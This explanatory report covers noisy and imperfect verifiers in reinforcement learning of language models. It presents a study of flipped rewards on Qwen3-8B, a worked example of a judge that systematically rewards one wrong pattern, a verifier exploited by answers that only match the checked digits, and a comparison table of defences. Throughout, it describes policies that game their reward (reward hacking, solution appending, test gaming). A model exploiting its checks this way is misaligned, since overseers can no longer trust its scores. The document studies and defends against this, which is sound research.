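Some errors may not need fixing. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed every result for that group of responses with a probability equal to the noise rate. Late in training, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean runs' 89.0 at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially.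 The 95% interval at 20% noise allows a loss of up to 2.9 points, so the safe level is uncertain.

The mathematics explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal, in the right direction. Reversing 10% of results for single responses did more harm than reversing results for whole groups (best scores of 86.4 and 89.1), probably because it changes which response in a group looks best.

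Errors from real judges did more harm than the controlled noise. When a 4-billion-parameter model predicted the test results instead, the policy's true score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2 while the judge's reward kept rising. Plesner and colleagues call this pattern consistent with overoptimisation. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

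The same error rate can be harmless or ruinous depending on where the errors fall. Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In one case the false positives are random. In the other, the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the wrong answers, and rejects the rest. It accepts 26% of all responses either way, so the earlier formula for the average advantage gives:

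| Response | Random errors | Errors on one pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Wrong, with the pattern | −0.36 | 1.69 |
| Wrong, without it | −0.36 | −0.59 |

When the judge's errors are random, training discourages every kind of wrong answer because none earns more than the average response. But if the judge wrongly rewards one pattern, training reinforces that pattern more than correct answers, and the judge's false-positive rate rises as the policy produces the pattern more often.

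Taking more samples from the same judge can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* builds a simple case in which a model has to replace each digit of a number by a rule, and the verifier checks only the last pair. A hacked answer with only that pair right earns the same reward as a correct answer, however often the verifier grades it. Only the separate audits, which use the true labels, can distinguish the two.

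### Comparison with format rules

None of the experiments on these alternatives includes solution appending, the exploit where the evidence for format rules is strongest. The methods act at different points, so a team could combine most of them with a format check.

| Method | What it needs | What it stopped in tests | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | A policy that can already follow the format | Solution appending | Some correct answers; slower learning if the policy doesn't know the format |
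| Retraining the judge on empty answers | 180,000 labelled examples for Master-RM | Nearly all false positives on ten strings, but with no training run | Fine-tuning, and more of it for each new kind of exploit |
| Adversarial auditing | Preference data and the reward model's activations | Much of the sycophancy, padding and test gaming, with scalar reward models | An extra adversarial training run and many settings to tune |
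| KL penalty | A copy of the starting model | Part of the hacking on judged maths | Slower learning, even with an exact reward |
| Gradient regularisation | A second gradient calculation per update | More of the hacking on judged maths than an untuned KL penalty | About 1% more time in one set-up; possible attraction to flat but wrong optima |
| Joint training | Known answers; for *Cooper*, also an outside language model | Hacking of a fixed reward model, according to *Cooper*; *RL Tango* didn't measure this | Extra training for the judge, which can collapse too |
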